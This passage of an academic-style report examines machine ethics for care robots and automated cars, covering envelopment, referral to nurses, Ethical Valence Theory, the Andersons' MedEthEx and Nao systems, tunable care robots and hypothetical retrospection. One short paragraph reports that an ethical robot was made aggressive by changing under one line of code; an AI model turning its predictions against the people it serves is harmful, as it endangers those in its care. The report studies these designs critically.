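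Another version of the argument is that robots should be made more capable. Formosa and Ryan discuss a paper by Keith Miller and colleagues about Winfield's experiments, in which a robot sometimes hesitated between two "humans" heading for a hole and rescued neither. Miller and colleagues observe that making the robot more capable would have solved this problem, but making it more ethical would not. They are right about the hole, since a fast enough robot could save both. The point applies less well to a robot handing out medicine when there is too little for everyone. In the woman's case, a better medical model might show that the missed dose is harmless, which would remove most of the conflict. But if it showed that the dose was vital, the robot would still have to respond to her refusal.

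Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that safety falls short only because people choose to put robots in such situations. They compare this with landmines, which no government has to use just because they exist. On the other side, Susan and Michael Anderson argue in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* that there are too few carers, and that someone who wants to stay at home may have no trained person to help her. If so, keeping the robot out also harms people, unlike keeping landmines out.

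Adam Poulsen, in the same paper, would combine safety with ethical choice and always put safety first. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that respects an impatient user's independence by letting her take over the steering, but locks her out of the controls if she is about to hit something. This ordering, called lexical priority, works because "safety" here means avoiding collisions, which rarely conflicts with what the user wants. If safety included her long-term health, the same ordering would make a care robot report every refusal that put her health at risk, and her independence would count only when there was no such risk. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as safety, and that decision is a large part of the ethical question.

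Ethical software can also make a robot less safe. Winfield reports that he and Dieter Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. The robot predicted how its actions would affect a person, and it could use the same prediction equally well to work against her. This is a serious reason to keep such software simple and well protected, though a hacker could also do damage with a robot that only dispensed pills.

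Some machine ethicists hope that ethical robots would win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public would be trusting. To be trusted, the algorithm would need to be open to scrutiny, the designers would need a code of conduct, and the development process would need standards and certificates. None of these measures requires the robot to reason about ethics. Formosa and Ryan partly agree. They distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding why someone acts, and concede that ethical reasoning could reduce the first kind. For example, a plain bomb explodes when dropped, but one with ethical constraints might not if it detects a child nearby.

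Winfield doubts that trust would depend on a robot's ethics. He thinks an elderly person might come to trust a robot that behaves as she expects, and that the robot should be able to answer questions such as "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" A robot with a fixed rule can answer this question more easily than one that weighs reasons.

### Restricting the setting

If a robot is safe only in some places, its owners can keep it in those places. Formosa and Ryan discuss Scott Robbins's term for this, "envelopment". Engineers have enveloped an AI system when they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For example, a dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box, so nobody has to worry about a mechanical arm hitting someone while reaching for a plate. For driverless cars, the box would be a zone with special road markings and no pedestrians, cyclists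 or human drivers.

Formosa and Ryan object that such zones might make people less safe overall, because everyone outside them would still depend on human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous. They add that even inside a zone, a car can break down in front of another, or an animal can get through the fence. The first objection depends on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, which is a factual question. The second shows only that envelopment is imperfect, and a fence that keeps out most animals may still be worth building.

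Software boundaries can fail too, because a program with access to other systems may use them in ways that its designers did not foresee.

In home care, the closest thing to a dishwasher is the locked pill dispenser, which is already in common use. Dispensers typically sound a reminder when a dose is due, and many message a relative or carer if nobody removes it in time. The dispenser does not need to reason about the woman's rights, because it cannot follow her around, argue with her or hide a tablet in her food. But it also cannot detect whether she refused the dose, forgot it or fell asleep, so it reports a refusal to the carer as a missed dose.

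A mobile robot could ask which of these had happened. But to envelop that robot as thoroughly as a dishwasher is enveloped, its owners would have to control whatever might affect its work, including the furniture, the visitors and perhaps the woman's habits. This would defeat much of the robot's purpose, which was to let her continue living in her own way.

Restricting the robot's functions is usually more promising than restricting its surroundings. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Erica Neely compares some robots to the extendable grabbers that people use to reach high shelves. A grabber works the same way whether its user is reaching for a sock or a syringe of heroin, and few users would want it to distinguish between them. A robot that only carries things could bring the tablets when the woman asks for them and otherwise leave them alone. Neely thinks that a robot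 that looks after someone's health is different, because care involves comfort and the right to refuse treatment as well as health. The Andersons want to keep people in the loop where the ethics is disputed, which would restrict robots by subject rather than by function.

Someone who often forgets her tablets and wants to be reminded would be worse off without reminders and reports, but the carrying robot may be enough for someone who forgets once a year. A doctor can find out how often a patient forgets and whether she wants reminders before anybody buys a robot.

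### Leaving the decision to a person

A robot that does remind her could refer every refusal to a nurse. Many doses can wait until the nurse answers, but some cannot, so the service needs someone on call at night.

The number of calls matters more. Suppose a home-care service looks after 1,000 people who each take medicine three times a day, and they refuse one dose in twenty. The robots would report 150 refusals a day. At five minutes each, these would take 12.5 hours of nursing time, most of it probably spent on people it would have been right to leave alone. The robots could reduce the number by reporting only the refusals that matter, but the nurse would then decide only the cases they reported, as with the monitor that can stay silent.

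People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive-care units for 31 days. Each bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers checked, about 89 per cent were false. A home robot would produce fewer alarms, because a flat has far fewer sensors than an intensive-care unit. But a nurse at a call centre can't look at the patient, as a nurse in the next room can, and has to telephone her, perhaps waking her, to find out whether an alarm was false.

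Simple rules can limit the calls. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, mentions rigid devices that remind the person every time, or that always call the physician after three refusals. Three is reasonable for some drugs, but if the woman takes her heart tablet once a day, the doctor hears nothing until the third evening, which may be too late. A rule that suits the heart tablet would produce needless calls about her vitamins, so a careful designer would set a different number for each drug. Misselhorn also notes that the robotic butlers often imagined for home care existed as prototypes but were not yet on the market, so the rigid device is the more realistic comparison for now.

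Reporting refusals can also change how the patient behaves. If every refusal leads to a telephone call, she has a reason to accept the tablet and drop it into a plant pot. The robot will record that she took it, and the nurse will know less than if the robot had reported nothing. A daily visitor might notice the tablets in the soil.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the outcome. Suppose the nurse receives the message "dose refused, 21:04", decides to wait, and the woman collapses overnight. According to the records, a qualified person made the decision. But the nurse relied on the robot's message, which may have left out that the woman sounded confused. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a decision only if she has the information, time and authority to decide differently. A nurse who receives 150 such messages a day probably lacks the time, so leaving the decisions to her mostly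 gives the service someone to blame.

### Settling the ethics at design

Designers can avoid having the machine make ethical judgments by deciding in advance what it should do. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) defend this approach in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* and reject the idea that machines make ethical decisions. They argue that a computer that labels a picture "cat" knows nothing about real cats, and that it doesn't understand dignity or justice either. In their view, people wrongly attribute moral agency to machines whose actions have no moral dimension of their own.

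Their view still leaves a role for machine ethics. They imagine a coffee machine that serves coffee without anyone pressing a button. People who watch it for a while notice that it serves young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but its behaviour looks like discrimination to everyone in the queue. Machines that act without a command therefore need built-in limits, chosen by people, on what they may do to others.

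Evans and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply ethics to such a machine. Structural ethics concerns how companies design and run it, including privacy, transparency and accountability. Tactical ethics concerns what it does when it cannot satisfy everyone. If the coffee machine has one dose of sugar left, a transparent design does not determine whether the sugar should go to its thirsty user or to a bystander with dangerously low blood sugar.

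Ethical Valence Theory is their tactical method for cars. It has three parts:

- A claim is what each road user can demand of the car, mainly safety. It is stronger for people who would suffer worse injuries.
- A valence is a weight that adjusts someone's claim according to what the public finds acceptable. It might depend on whether the person is a pedestrian, for example, or a child.
- A profile is the rule for choosing between conflicting claims. One profile protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put the passenger at severe risk.

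In ordinary driving, the car maximises a reward R. If an action leads to no collision,

R = performance + traffic rules + Σ wᵢ · proximityᵢ

Performance measures how well the car follows its route. Proximityᵢ is a negative number that reflects how closely the car's path converges on that of road user i. The weight wᵢ comes from the valences, and a larger weight makes the car slow down or keep further away. If the action leads to a collision, the reward is a fixed penalty multiplied by wᵢ.

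When every available action leads to a collision, the car compares expected harm instead. The harm to person k is

hₖ = cₖ · |change in k's velocity|

where cₖ reflects how easily that kind of road user suffers a serious injury. The car multiplies the harm in each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds the results:

Hₖ(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · hₖ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the present situation, a is the action and s′ is a situation that could follow.

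In an invented example, braking gives the passenger an expected harm of 1 and a cyclist 5, while swerving into a barrier gives the passenger 6 and the cyclist 0. The total is 6 either way, so adding up the harm doesn't favour either option. The car brakes under a rule that minimises the largest individual harm. Under the profile that protects the person with the highest valence, it swerves if the cyclist has the higher valence and "severe" harm begins at 7, but not if "severe" begins at 5.5.

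Evans and colleagues adapt the second rule from John Rawls's theory of justice and add restrictions. The car must keep obeying the traffic code and must not endanger people who had no part in creating the emergency, for example by driving onto the pavement. It also may not reduce the largest harm if doing so raises the harm to anyone else above a danger threshold. Evans and colleagues want people to review the profiles and valences as laws and public opinion change, and they do not claim that one profile is correct.

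The valences are the most disputable part. Evans and colleagues say that valences should not measure how popular someone is in society, but they list age groups and genders among the possible criteria. For the rule about uninvolved people, they cite the ninth guideline of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which also prohibits distinguishing between people by age or gender in unavoidable accidents. A valence based on pedestrians' vulnerability would be much easier to defend than one based on how the public feels about old people.

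It is also doubtful that this method avoids ethical reasoning, at least as this report defines it for machines. When the car acts, it represents the strength of each person's claim and uses it to choose. The car does not understand what a claim is, but the definition does not require it to. The theory's more distinctive feature is that human experts decide in advance which facts can carry ethical weight.

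This suits emergency driving, where most claims are to physical safety and the car can compare them on one scale. The medication case is harder because both claims are the woman's own and only one is about safety. She and her doctor could still write a profile such as "accept a refusal unless the missed dose is likely to put her in hospital, and in that case ask once and then notify the nurse". This profile would work well on most evenings, but not on one when she gave a reason nobody had listed, such as dizziness.

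### Objections to moral reasoning in a machine

Each substitute has drawbacks, but giving the machine ethical reasoning may have worse ones. Critics often begin with the lack of an agreed moral theory. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins report that Ryan Tonkens considers the whole project moot for this reason. They add that a machine's consistency benefits the public only if somebody already knows the right answers, since a consistent machine with a wrong principle makes the same mistake every time.

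Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about a good deal, including the basic principles of medical ethics, and make hard decisions every day despite their remaining disagreements. Sison and Redín find the comparison with medical ethics inadequate. Both sides have a point in the medication case, because doctors widely agree that a competent adult may refuse a tablet, but there is no consensus on how often a robot may ask her to reconsider.

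Moral disagreement also affects the alternatives to ethical reasoning. Whoever writes the rule "call after three refusals" has taken a position on the same question, probably without advice from an ethicist. The objection from disagreement is strongest against a machine that applies one general theory everywhere. It gives little reason to prefer a fixed rule to a machine that weighs a few widely accepted considerations.

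The second objection is that people may lose moral skill. Aristotle thought that people acquire moral understanding through practice, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor warns that handing moral work to machines could deprive people of that practice. In care work, for example, a new carer learns how to respond to a refusal by hearing many, most of them harmless. If robots deal with all the harmless ones, she may meet her first refusal in an emergency.

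Formosa and Ryan answer that people would still practise in their relationships, in deciding how to live, and even in suitable video games. They also think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions just so that people can keep making worse ones. Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin people's memories, which Poulsen says has never been shown to be true. But playing a video game is poor practice for dealing with a frightened patient, and Poulsen's comparison doesn't show that every skill survives automation. A better reply is that the loss comes from automating the task, since even a locked dispenser with no ethics takes the easy refusals away from the carer.

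A third concern is that responsibility becomes blurred. Formosa and Ryan divide this into three worries: people may blame the robot when they should blame its maker, nobody may be fully to blame, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. They regard these as practical problems that law can solve. A manufacturer could accept full legal liability, or all users could pay into compulsory insurance. Dog owners are already responsible for what their dogs do, even though they don't control every move.

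Insurance would pay for the woman's treatment, but it would not satisfy relatives who want a particular person held to account. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap. The Andersons want the blame to fall on the people who design and build the machine, and they welcome that the machine itself cannot be blamed. Their view is fairly easy to apply to a program that follows a stated principle, but harder if the robot learned from its user, because the manufacturer can say that it was doing what she had taught it.

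The most radical objection comes from Sison and Redín, who argue that machines cannot act morally because they cannot act voluntarily. For Aristotle, an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows what the act involves. A machine has no desires from which an act could originate. Its designers give it its goal, and it only works out the means. Sison and Redín use Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, or production, which people judge by technique, and *praxis*, or action, which reflects the worth of the person acting. A robot can be a good or bad instrument for delivering tablets, but it cannot deliver them generously or unjustly.

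On this view, responsibility remains with people even when they are not at the controls. A driver who ignores the instructions and sits in the back seat of an automated car on a busy motorway does not want it to crash, but if it does, he has voluntarily done what caused the crash. An owner who ignored a warning that a care robot couldn't recognise confusion would be in a similar position.

Sison and Redín also hold that free agents must be able to act badly, but the Andersons consider it an advantage that their machines could not. Sison and Redín are asking what deserves moral praise, whereas the Andersons are asking what should look after someone. If the woman says her tablets make her dizzy, a program that treats this as a reason to contact the doctor serves her better than one that ignores it, even though neither acts voluntarily. The neo-Aristotelian argument therefore counts against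 calling the robot a moral agent, but hardly against giving it ethical considerations to compute with.

Sison and Redín say that moral judgement has to cover all of life, whereas machines work in limited domains. This matters for design because a robot with information about medicines but not about grief may misinterpret a patient's refusal of medication on the anniversary of a husband's death.

### Reasons for automating some moral decisions

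Despite these objections, people may have reasons to let machines make some moral decisions. Conitzer (2024) gives seven in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, though he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks in any of his examples. He also accepts that moral reasoning, unlike logic or probability, has no widely endorsed mathematical framework.

| Reason | Conitzer's example | Can people review the decision? |
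|---|---|---|
| Speed | A car must brake hard or swerve around an accident | No, there is no time |
| Scale | A company decides which of millions of users should see a sensitive advertisement | Yes, by checking samples |
| Complex optimisation | A kidney exchange matches donors with patients | Yes, by comparing the result with a human one |
| Better models of the world | An AI system chooses which new drug to propose | Only with difficulty, if nobody can follow its reasons |
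| Transparency of process | A hospital allocates scarce resources by a policy fixed in advance | Yes, but overruling the policy reduces the benefit |
| Poor human judgement | A program holds back an email written after a night of drinking | Sometimes, if another person can look at it quickly |
| Economic efficiency | A health hotline chooses which callers speak to a person | Yes, by checking samples |

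The kidney example is a problem for a popular compromise, in which a program suggests options and a committee chooses one. There are usually far too many possible matchings to show the committee all of them. If the program makes its shortlist without any moral reasoning, it may leave out the best matching without the committee knowing. The compromise works much better for a care robot, which has only a handful of options.

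Scale and cost are better reasons to automate the response to a refused tablet than speed, which is seldom relevant. A service with 150 refusals a day cannot discuss each one. Human judgement may also be poor at the end of a double shift, and tired staff may not always treat polite and rude patients alike, as a policy fixed in advance would.

Conitzer's suggestion of checking samples would help with refusals that the robot accepts without telling anyone. Each month, a nurse could review 50 of them to see whether any had been dangerous. This would take less of her time than deciding every case, and it might reveal a fault that no single case would show. But she would be reading about refusals that the robot had kept private, so the service would need the patients' consent. The review would also find a mistake only after someone had missed the dose.

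### A robot that follows its user's values

Most of the proposals so far let someone other than the patient decide what counts as the right response. Misselhorn considers this paternalistic. She uses Rawls's idea of the burdens of judgement, which holds that careful and reasonable people can weigh the same evidence and values differently. If so, a panel of experts has no special authority over a decision that mainly affects one competent adult, and a public vote would only add the majority's paternalism to that of the experts.

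She proposes a "moral avatar", a robot that extends its user's moral character. Its designers begin with Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capability approach, which lists what people need to flourish, such as bodily health and the freedom to form their own idea of a good life. Interviews or focus groups with people who need care make the list more specific. The robot then shows its user everyday scenarios in which these values conflict, and infers from the answers how the user ranks them. It applies this ranking to new situations and keeps refining it. The user can override the robot at any time, and the robot should report its faults and switch itself off if it becomes unsafe.

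Misselhorn prefers scenarios to watching how the user behaves, because constant observation might violate the privacy that the user values. Responding to scenarios also exercises the user's moral judgement, so the robot does not simply take that work away from her. A relative who fills in for her might be tempted to impose his own views, which a working avatar would not do.

In the case of the refused medication, the avatar combines two of the substitutes. The woman settles the general question in advance, and the robot extends her answers to evenings she did not describe. If she ranks independence well above health, the robot accepts her promise to ring the doctor in the morning. If she worries a lot about her heart, it asks whether it may ring tonight.

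The override protects her only partly, because she can stop a robot that is asking too many questions but cannot take back a message the nurse has already read. The robot should therefore require more evidence about her wishes before it discloses anything than before it asks her something. A profile built from ten scenarios may also be a poor guide to her wishes in a new situation, and she may accept risks in a hypothetical question that she would not accept when short of breath.

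Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. This excludes many who need care. It also means the robot must detect when its user no longer fits that description. A high fever could impair the woman's cognition for a single night, and her profile would not show the change.

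## Giving a care robot explicit ethical principles

Misselhorn's avatar starts from one user's values, but Michael and Susan Anderson started from a question on which they thought medical ethicists agree, namely when a carer should challenge a patient's refusal. Their program learned a principle from the agreed answers, and that principle takes account of how autonomous the refusal is.

### Learning a principle from refused treatments

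The Andersons built their first medical system, MedEthEx, with Chris Armen. It advises a health-care worker on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx balances three duties from biomedical ethics: respecting autonomy, preventing harm (nonmaleficence) and doing good (beneficence). It scores each option on each duty from −2 (serious violation) to 2 (full satisfaction).

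On this scale the dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The Andersons took the right answers from a discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. They gave the program four cases, and reversed the options in each to make four examples of wrong answers. The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule behind examples. It started with the claim that every option is better than every other, and added conditions until the claim fitted all eight examples.

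The resulting principle tells the worker to challenge a refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence at all or violate beneficence severely. The program expresses such conditions as minimum differences between two options' scores. Let ΔA, ΔN and ΔB be the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, on autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. Suppose that trying again scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not. On each of the other duties, suppose that accepting scores 0, −1 or −2, depending on what the patient stands to lose, and trying again scores 0, 1 or 2 to match. The principle then becomes

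try again if ΔA ≥ −2 and (ΔN ≥ 1 or ΔB ≥ 3)

and otherwise accept the refusal. It gives these verdicts on four evenings in the woman's flat:

| What she refuses, and why | ΔA | ΔN | ΔB | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her heart tablet, knowing the risk | −3 | 4 | 4 | Accept |
| Her heart tablet, wrongly believing that she took it at lunch | −2 | 4 | 4 | Try again |
| A vitamin, because of the same mistake | −2 | 0 | 2 | Accept |
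| A harmless but very effective sleeping aid, because of the same mistake | −2 | 0 | 4 | Try again |

No amount of harm can change the first verdict, so the principle protects an informed refusal as strictly as a constraint would. The Andersons wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had stated this principle before, although the ethicists' judgements implied it.

### From an adviser to a robot

MedEthEx leaves the action to a person. The Andersons then used the same approach in EthEl, an eldercare system that acts on its own conclusions, and in a small humanoid robot called Nao. *Robot Be Good*, in Scientific American, describes how Nao finds the patient, brings her the medicine, talks to her and, if necessary, emails an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also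 enters the most good the dose could do and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot uses these figures to keep recalculating how far each option satisfies or violates the three duties.

Suppose the harm grows steadily to a maximum of m over T hours, so that after t hours it has reached m · t / T. If m is 2, the harm reaches 1 after four hours when T is 8 and after twelve hours when T is 24. A robot that emails the doctor when the harm reaches 1 will wait three times as long for the drug with the longer T, without needing a separate rule for each medicine.

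But the robot's principle drops the adviser's condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous. The robot challenges the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The Andersons assume that the patient is competent, and for such a patient the change reverses the verdict. When the woman knowingly refuses her heart tablet, MedEthEx recommends accepting her decision, but Nao will eventually email her doctor. The change may have been practical, since a robot that hears only "no" can hardly tell an informed refusal from a mistaken one.

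The step from adviser to robot also changed what "challenging" a refusal means. In EthEl, it means notifying the overseer rather than asking the patient again to reconsider. Notifying a doctor discloses the refusal to someone else, which asking the patient does not. Buchanan and Brock's cases were about asking patients to reconsider, so their verdicts give weaker support to a principle about notifying an overseer.

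Nao represents harm, benefit and autonomy explicitly, but if the woman tells it that the tablets make her dizzy, her reason changes neither the doctor's figures nor the robot's scores.

The Andersons' later system, GenEth, lets ethicists develop principles for other domains. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, GenEth identifies the ethical features of a situation, such as possible harm to a patient, and turns each into a duty to minimise or maximise it. It then learns from ethicists' verdicts which differences in how two actions score on these duties make one preferable. The Andersons and Vincent Berenz connected GenEth to a simulated Nao robot that chooses among six actions, including recharging, reminding a patient about medication and notifying an overseer. The features include honouring commitments, staying ready for work, respecting autonomy and preventing a patient from remaining immobile.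 Charging the battery is therefore a duty that competes with the others and becomes more pressing as the battery runs down.

### Whether this is more than multi-criteria decision-making

These systems reason ethically by the definition used here, because they represent autonomy and harm explicitly and use them to choose between options. But they also measure the options on several criteria and compare the results, as multi-criteria methods do.

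An ordinary weighted sum can match the principle behind MedEthEx in all 18 cases. Let h and b be the harm and the loss of benefit from accepting the refusal, each from 0 to 2, and let u be 1 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 0 if it is not. The sum recommends trying again if

6h + 3b − 20u > 4

Any harm contributes at least 6, which is enough. A severe loss of benefit also contributes 6, but a moderate one contributes only 3. A fully autonomous refusal subtracts 20, which is more than the maximum of 18 that harm and lost benefit can add together. The learned principle therefore adds nothing to the choices themselves in this dilemma.

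The learned principle does add a justification. The Andersons argue that a machine that judges correctly but has no principle to appeal to lacks something essential to an ethical agent. GenEth can show how two options compare on each duty and which principle it used to choose between them, which gives the woman a reason she can dispute. To attach such reasons to the weighted sum, a designer would first have to understand why its weights were right, and the learned principle already provides most of that explanation.

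Comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose the robot applies the medical principle to three options, scored on autonomy and nonmaleficence: accepting the refusal (2, 0), asking and returning (0, 1), and notifying the nurse (−2, 2). Asking beats accepting because it loses only 2 points of autonomy and prevents some harm. Notifying beats asking for the same reason. But notifying loses 4 points of autonomy compared with accepting, so accepting beats notifying.

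A score always produces a transitive ranking, so no score can reproduce such a circle. The explicit principle departs from optimisation here, but this is hardly an advantage, because it leaves the robot with no best action. The Andersons learned the principle for two options, and the scores here are invented, so the example does not show that the verdicts for their six-action robot are circular. However, six actions form 15 pairs, and somebody should check that the verdicts on those pairs contain no circles.

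### Comparing the principle with ethicists' judgements

The Andersons report that the principle learned from four cases gave the right answer in the other 14. This is encouraging, but the test was small and not very independent, because the correct answers came from the same discussion as the training cases. A program that always accepted the refusal would also be right in 11 of the 18 cases.

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had proposed a stricter test, modelled on Alan Turing's test for intelligence. A judge reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did in the same dilemma. The machine fails if the judge picks it as the less moral of the two significantly more often than the person. The Andersons thought this standard was too low because people often behave badly. They wanted to compare the machine's choices and reasons with those of a trained ethicist.

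They later gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas for which GenEth had learned principles. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of the five, who had worked on the project, agreed every time. The other four agreed with GenEth on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent.

The Andersons would leave disputed cases to people, and a program cannot match a consensus that does not exist, so it is fair for them to test only agreed cases. But a high score then shows only how well the program handles those cases. In the medication case, the robot should be allowed to act only on refusals about which ethicists already agree, and it would need a reliable way to recognise the others.

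### Separating the evidence from the judgement

Any principle depends on the scores it receives, and the Andersons treat gathering the necessary information as a separate and considerable challenge. Dennis and Fisher designed their ethical arbiter around this separation. Its evidence modules assess the options proposed by the robot's ordinary control software and express their findings as logical statements or equations. The arbiter then applies its rules to these findings.

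If a patient refuses a dose, the modules might report that missing it is dangerous, that she has not agreed to any disclosure and that she understands the danger. An arbiter that used the MedEthEx principle would then accept her refusal. If she were confused by a fever that the autonomy module failed to detect, the arbiter would apply a sound rule to a false statement and leave her without her medicine.

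Dennis and Fisher found that developers of existing systems had done little work on how a machine gets the evidence it needs for ethical reasoning. Their case studies either used very simple evidence or assumed that something else would supply it in the right form. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, generally credited as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, relied on the weapon to identify its targets accurately. A later version monitors conversations between carers and patients with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and so show less of what they feel. When it detects a cue such as a raised voice, which is much easier to recognise than an informed refusal, it intervenes with a remark or a gesture.

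Most of the systems Dennis and Fisher surveyed also only veto or rank actions that other software suggests. If the control software offers only "accept" and "notify", the arbiter cannot choose to ask the woman anything, however good its rules are. Dennis and Fisher therefore want ethical reasoning to be proactive, meaning that it can suggest actions of its own. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues pursue this aim in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* with a separate ethical layer that moderates the robot's actions. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that their architecture solves none of the problems they identify, though engineers can use it to see where each problem belongs.

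### Stakeholder preferences and a robot with adjustable character

Even with perfect evidence, an arbiter has to choose between its principles when they conflict. Vivek Nallur proposed that the telepresence robot make this choice according to the stated preferences of the people affected. If the woman has said that privacy matters more to her than being checked on in her bedroom, the robot follows the privacy principle there. A neighbour with the same robot could choose the opposite priority.

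In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a care robot that a care home can adjust in a similar way. The robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose in a log that a care worker reads several times a week, or alert the care worker immediately.

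The robot has two fixed rules: obey the resident, and report her if she acknowledges a reminder to take her medicine but doesn't take it. It also calculates how each option affects her wellbeing and autonomy. Another module can override the rules if a care expert's opinions on similar cases support doing so and the result suits the robot's "character". One practitioner with more than ten years' experience supplied the opinions, and the program consults the three stored cases most like the present one. The character consists of three settings: the value placed on autonomy, the value placed on wellbeing and the willingness to take risks.

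Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six cases that differed in how important the drug was and whether the resident had already missed two doses. In every case, the resident kept postponing and acknowledging the reminders without taking the drug.

| Case | Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate on all three | Favours wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
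| Minor drug, no earlier missed doses | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then alerts |
| Minor drug, two missed doses | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Alerts immediately |
| Moderately important drug, no earlier missed doses | Delays the alert | Delays the alert | Delays the alert | Alerts immediately |
| The other three cases | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately |

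The robots' character therefore mattered only when the stakes were fairly low. In the three most serious cases, the expert agreed with the rule about reporting, so even the robots that strongly favoured autonomy raised the alarm.

Two ethicists rated every robot's behaviour in every case from 1, completely unacceptable, to 5, highly acceptable. The 48 ratings averaged 4.1, and all but one were 3 or higher. But Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so a high rating may mean only that the robot behaved as its settings implied. One ethicist gave the two autonomy-focused robots a 3 for reporting two missed doses of a moderately important drug, reasoning that robots with such an extreme character should have overridden the expert. In the first case, the ethicists gave similar ratings to the moderate robot, which left the resident alone, and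 the wellbeing-focused one, which reported her, though a resident living with either robot would probably not find them equally acceptable.

The only rating below 3 went to the moderate robot for repeatedly reminding the resident about a minor drug. Its scoring explains much of this behaviour. Each further reminder lowers the autonomy score by 0.1, whereas an alert scores −0.7, so the robot can remind someone seven times before the last reminder scores as badly as one alert. The program represents autonomy explicitly but still nags the resident, because someone chose a small penalty for repeated reminders.

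Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that some reasonable combinations of responses are impossible. No setting makes the robot leave a resident alone when she misses a moderately important drug but report it immediately when she misses a minor one. A resident might want this if her blood-pressure tablets made her dizzy but she stopped walking whenever she skipped her painkillers. The simulated resident could not explain such a preference, because she could only postpone or acknowledge a reminder.

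### Several moral theories and uncertain results

The robots described so far choose one action at a time, but a decision about tonight's tablet may affect what the woman will accept tomorrow. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing between whole plans when their results are uncertain and several moral theories may give different verdicts on them.

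They use the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, which involves imagining each way a decision might turn out and considering whether someone looking back could fairly criticise it, given what was known at the time. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. People could later criticise the company for making the beauty product, because it passed up the chance to save lives, but they could not fairly criticise it for doing research that failed, because the risk was acceptable when the company took it.

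The program treats every possible course of events under a plan as an argument for that plan. A course of events under a rival plan attacks the argument if some moral theory judges that the rival turned out better and that it was also the better choice in advance. Each plan π then receives a "non-acceptability" score

N(π) = Σ P(h) · n(h)

where P(h) is the probability of a course of events h under the plan, and n(h) is the number of attacks on it. The program chooses the plan with the lowest score. Stakeholders can rank the theories equally or give one lexical priority, in which case a higher-ranked theory that prefers a plan blocks attacks on it from lower-ranked ones.

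If utilitarianism is the only theory the program uses, hypothetical retrospection always picks the plan with the highest expected utility. No other plan was a better choice in advance, so nothing can attack that plan, and every plan with a lower expected utility faces at least one attack. Hypothetical retrospection therefore differs from ordinary optimisation only when the program also uses other theories.

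Kolker and colleagues tested the program on Hal and Carla, the two diabetics in Badea's example. Hal is waiting for an insulin delivery and could take Carla's supply in the meantime. When Hal's welfare and Carla's had equal rank, the program chose stealing the insulin, with a non-acceptability score of 0.109. When Carla's welfare had priority, it chose waiting, with a score of 0. Adding an absolute ban on stealing to the equal-rank version raised the score for stealing to 0.237, but the program still chose it.

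The last result shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the program combines the theories. Even a theory that forbids stealing absolutely only adds objections to the total, so other objections can outweigh it. The program also counts objections separately for each theory, so entering two versions of the same theory would double its influence. Kolker and colleagues split concern for welfare into one theory about Hal and another about Carla. A care robot's designer would have to decide whether "respect her refusal" and "respect her privacy" are two theories or one, and the choice could change what the robot does.

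The program begins with multi-objective optimisation, which Dennis, a co-author, had advised against in earlier work with Fisher. This stage discards dominated plans, and in the tests just described it left eight. The program then uses the arguments to choose between the remaining plans in a way that people can reproduce afterwards, which meets part of Dennis's earlier objection. Each test took less than a tenth of a second, but the scenario had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory the program needs to grow exponentially, and recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

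### Negotiating over users' preferences

People's preferences can conflict, just as moral theories can, so a robot may have to choose between people. In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues consider two robots that serve different people and both need the only lift. Each robot has a profile of its user's ethical preferences, such as how much precedence elderly or injured people should have. The robots take turns to reveal facts about their users, and one gives way if its user's profile favours the other person.

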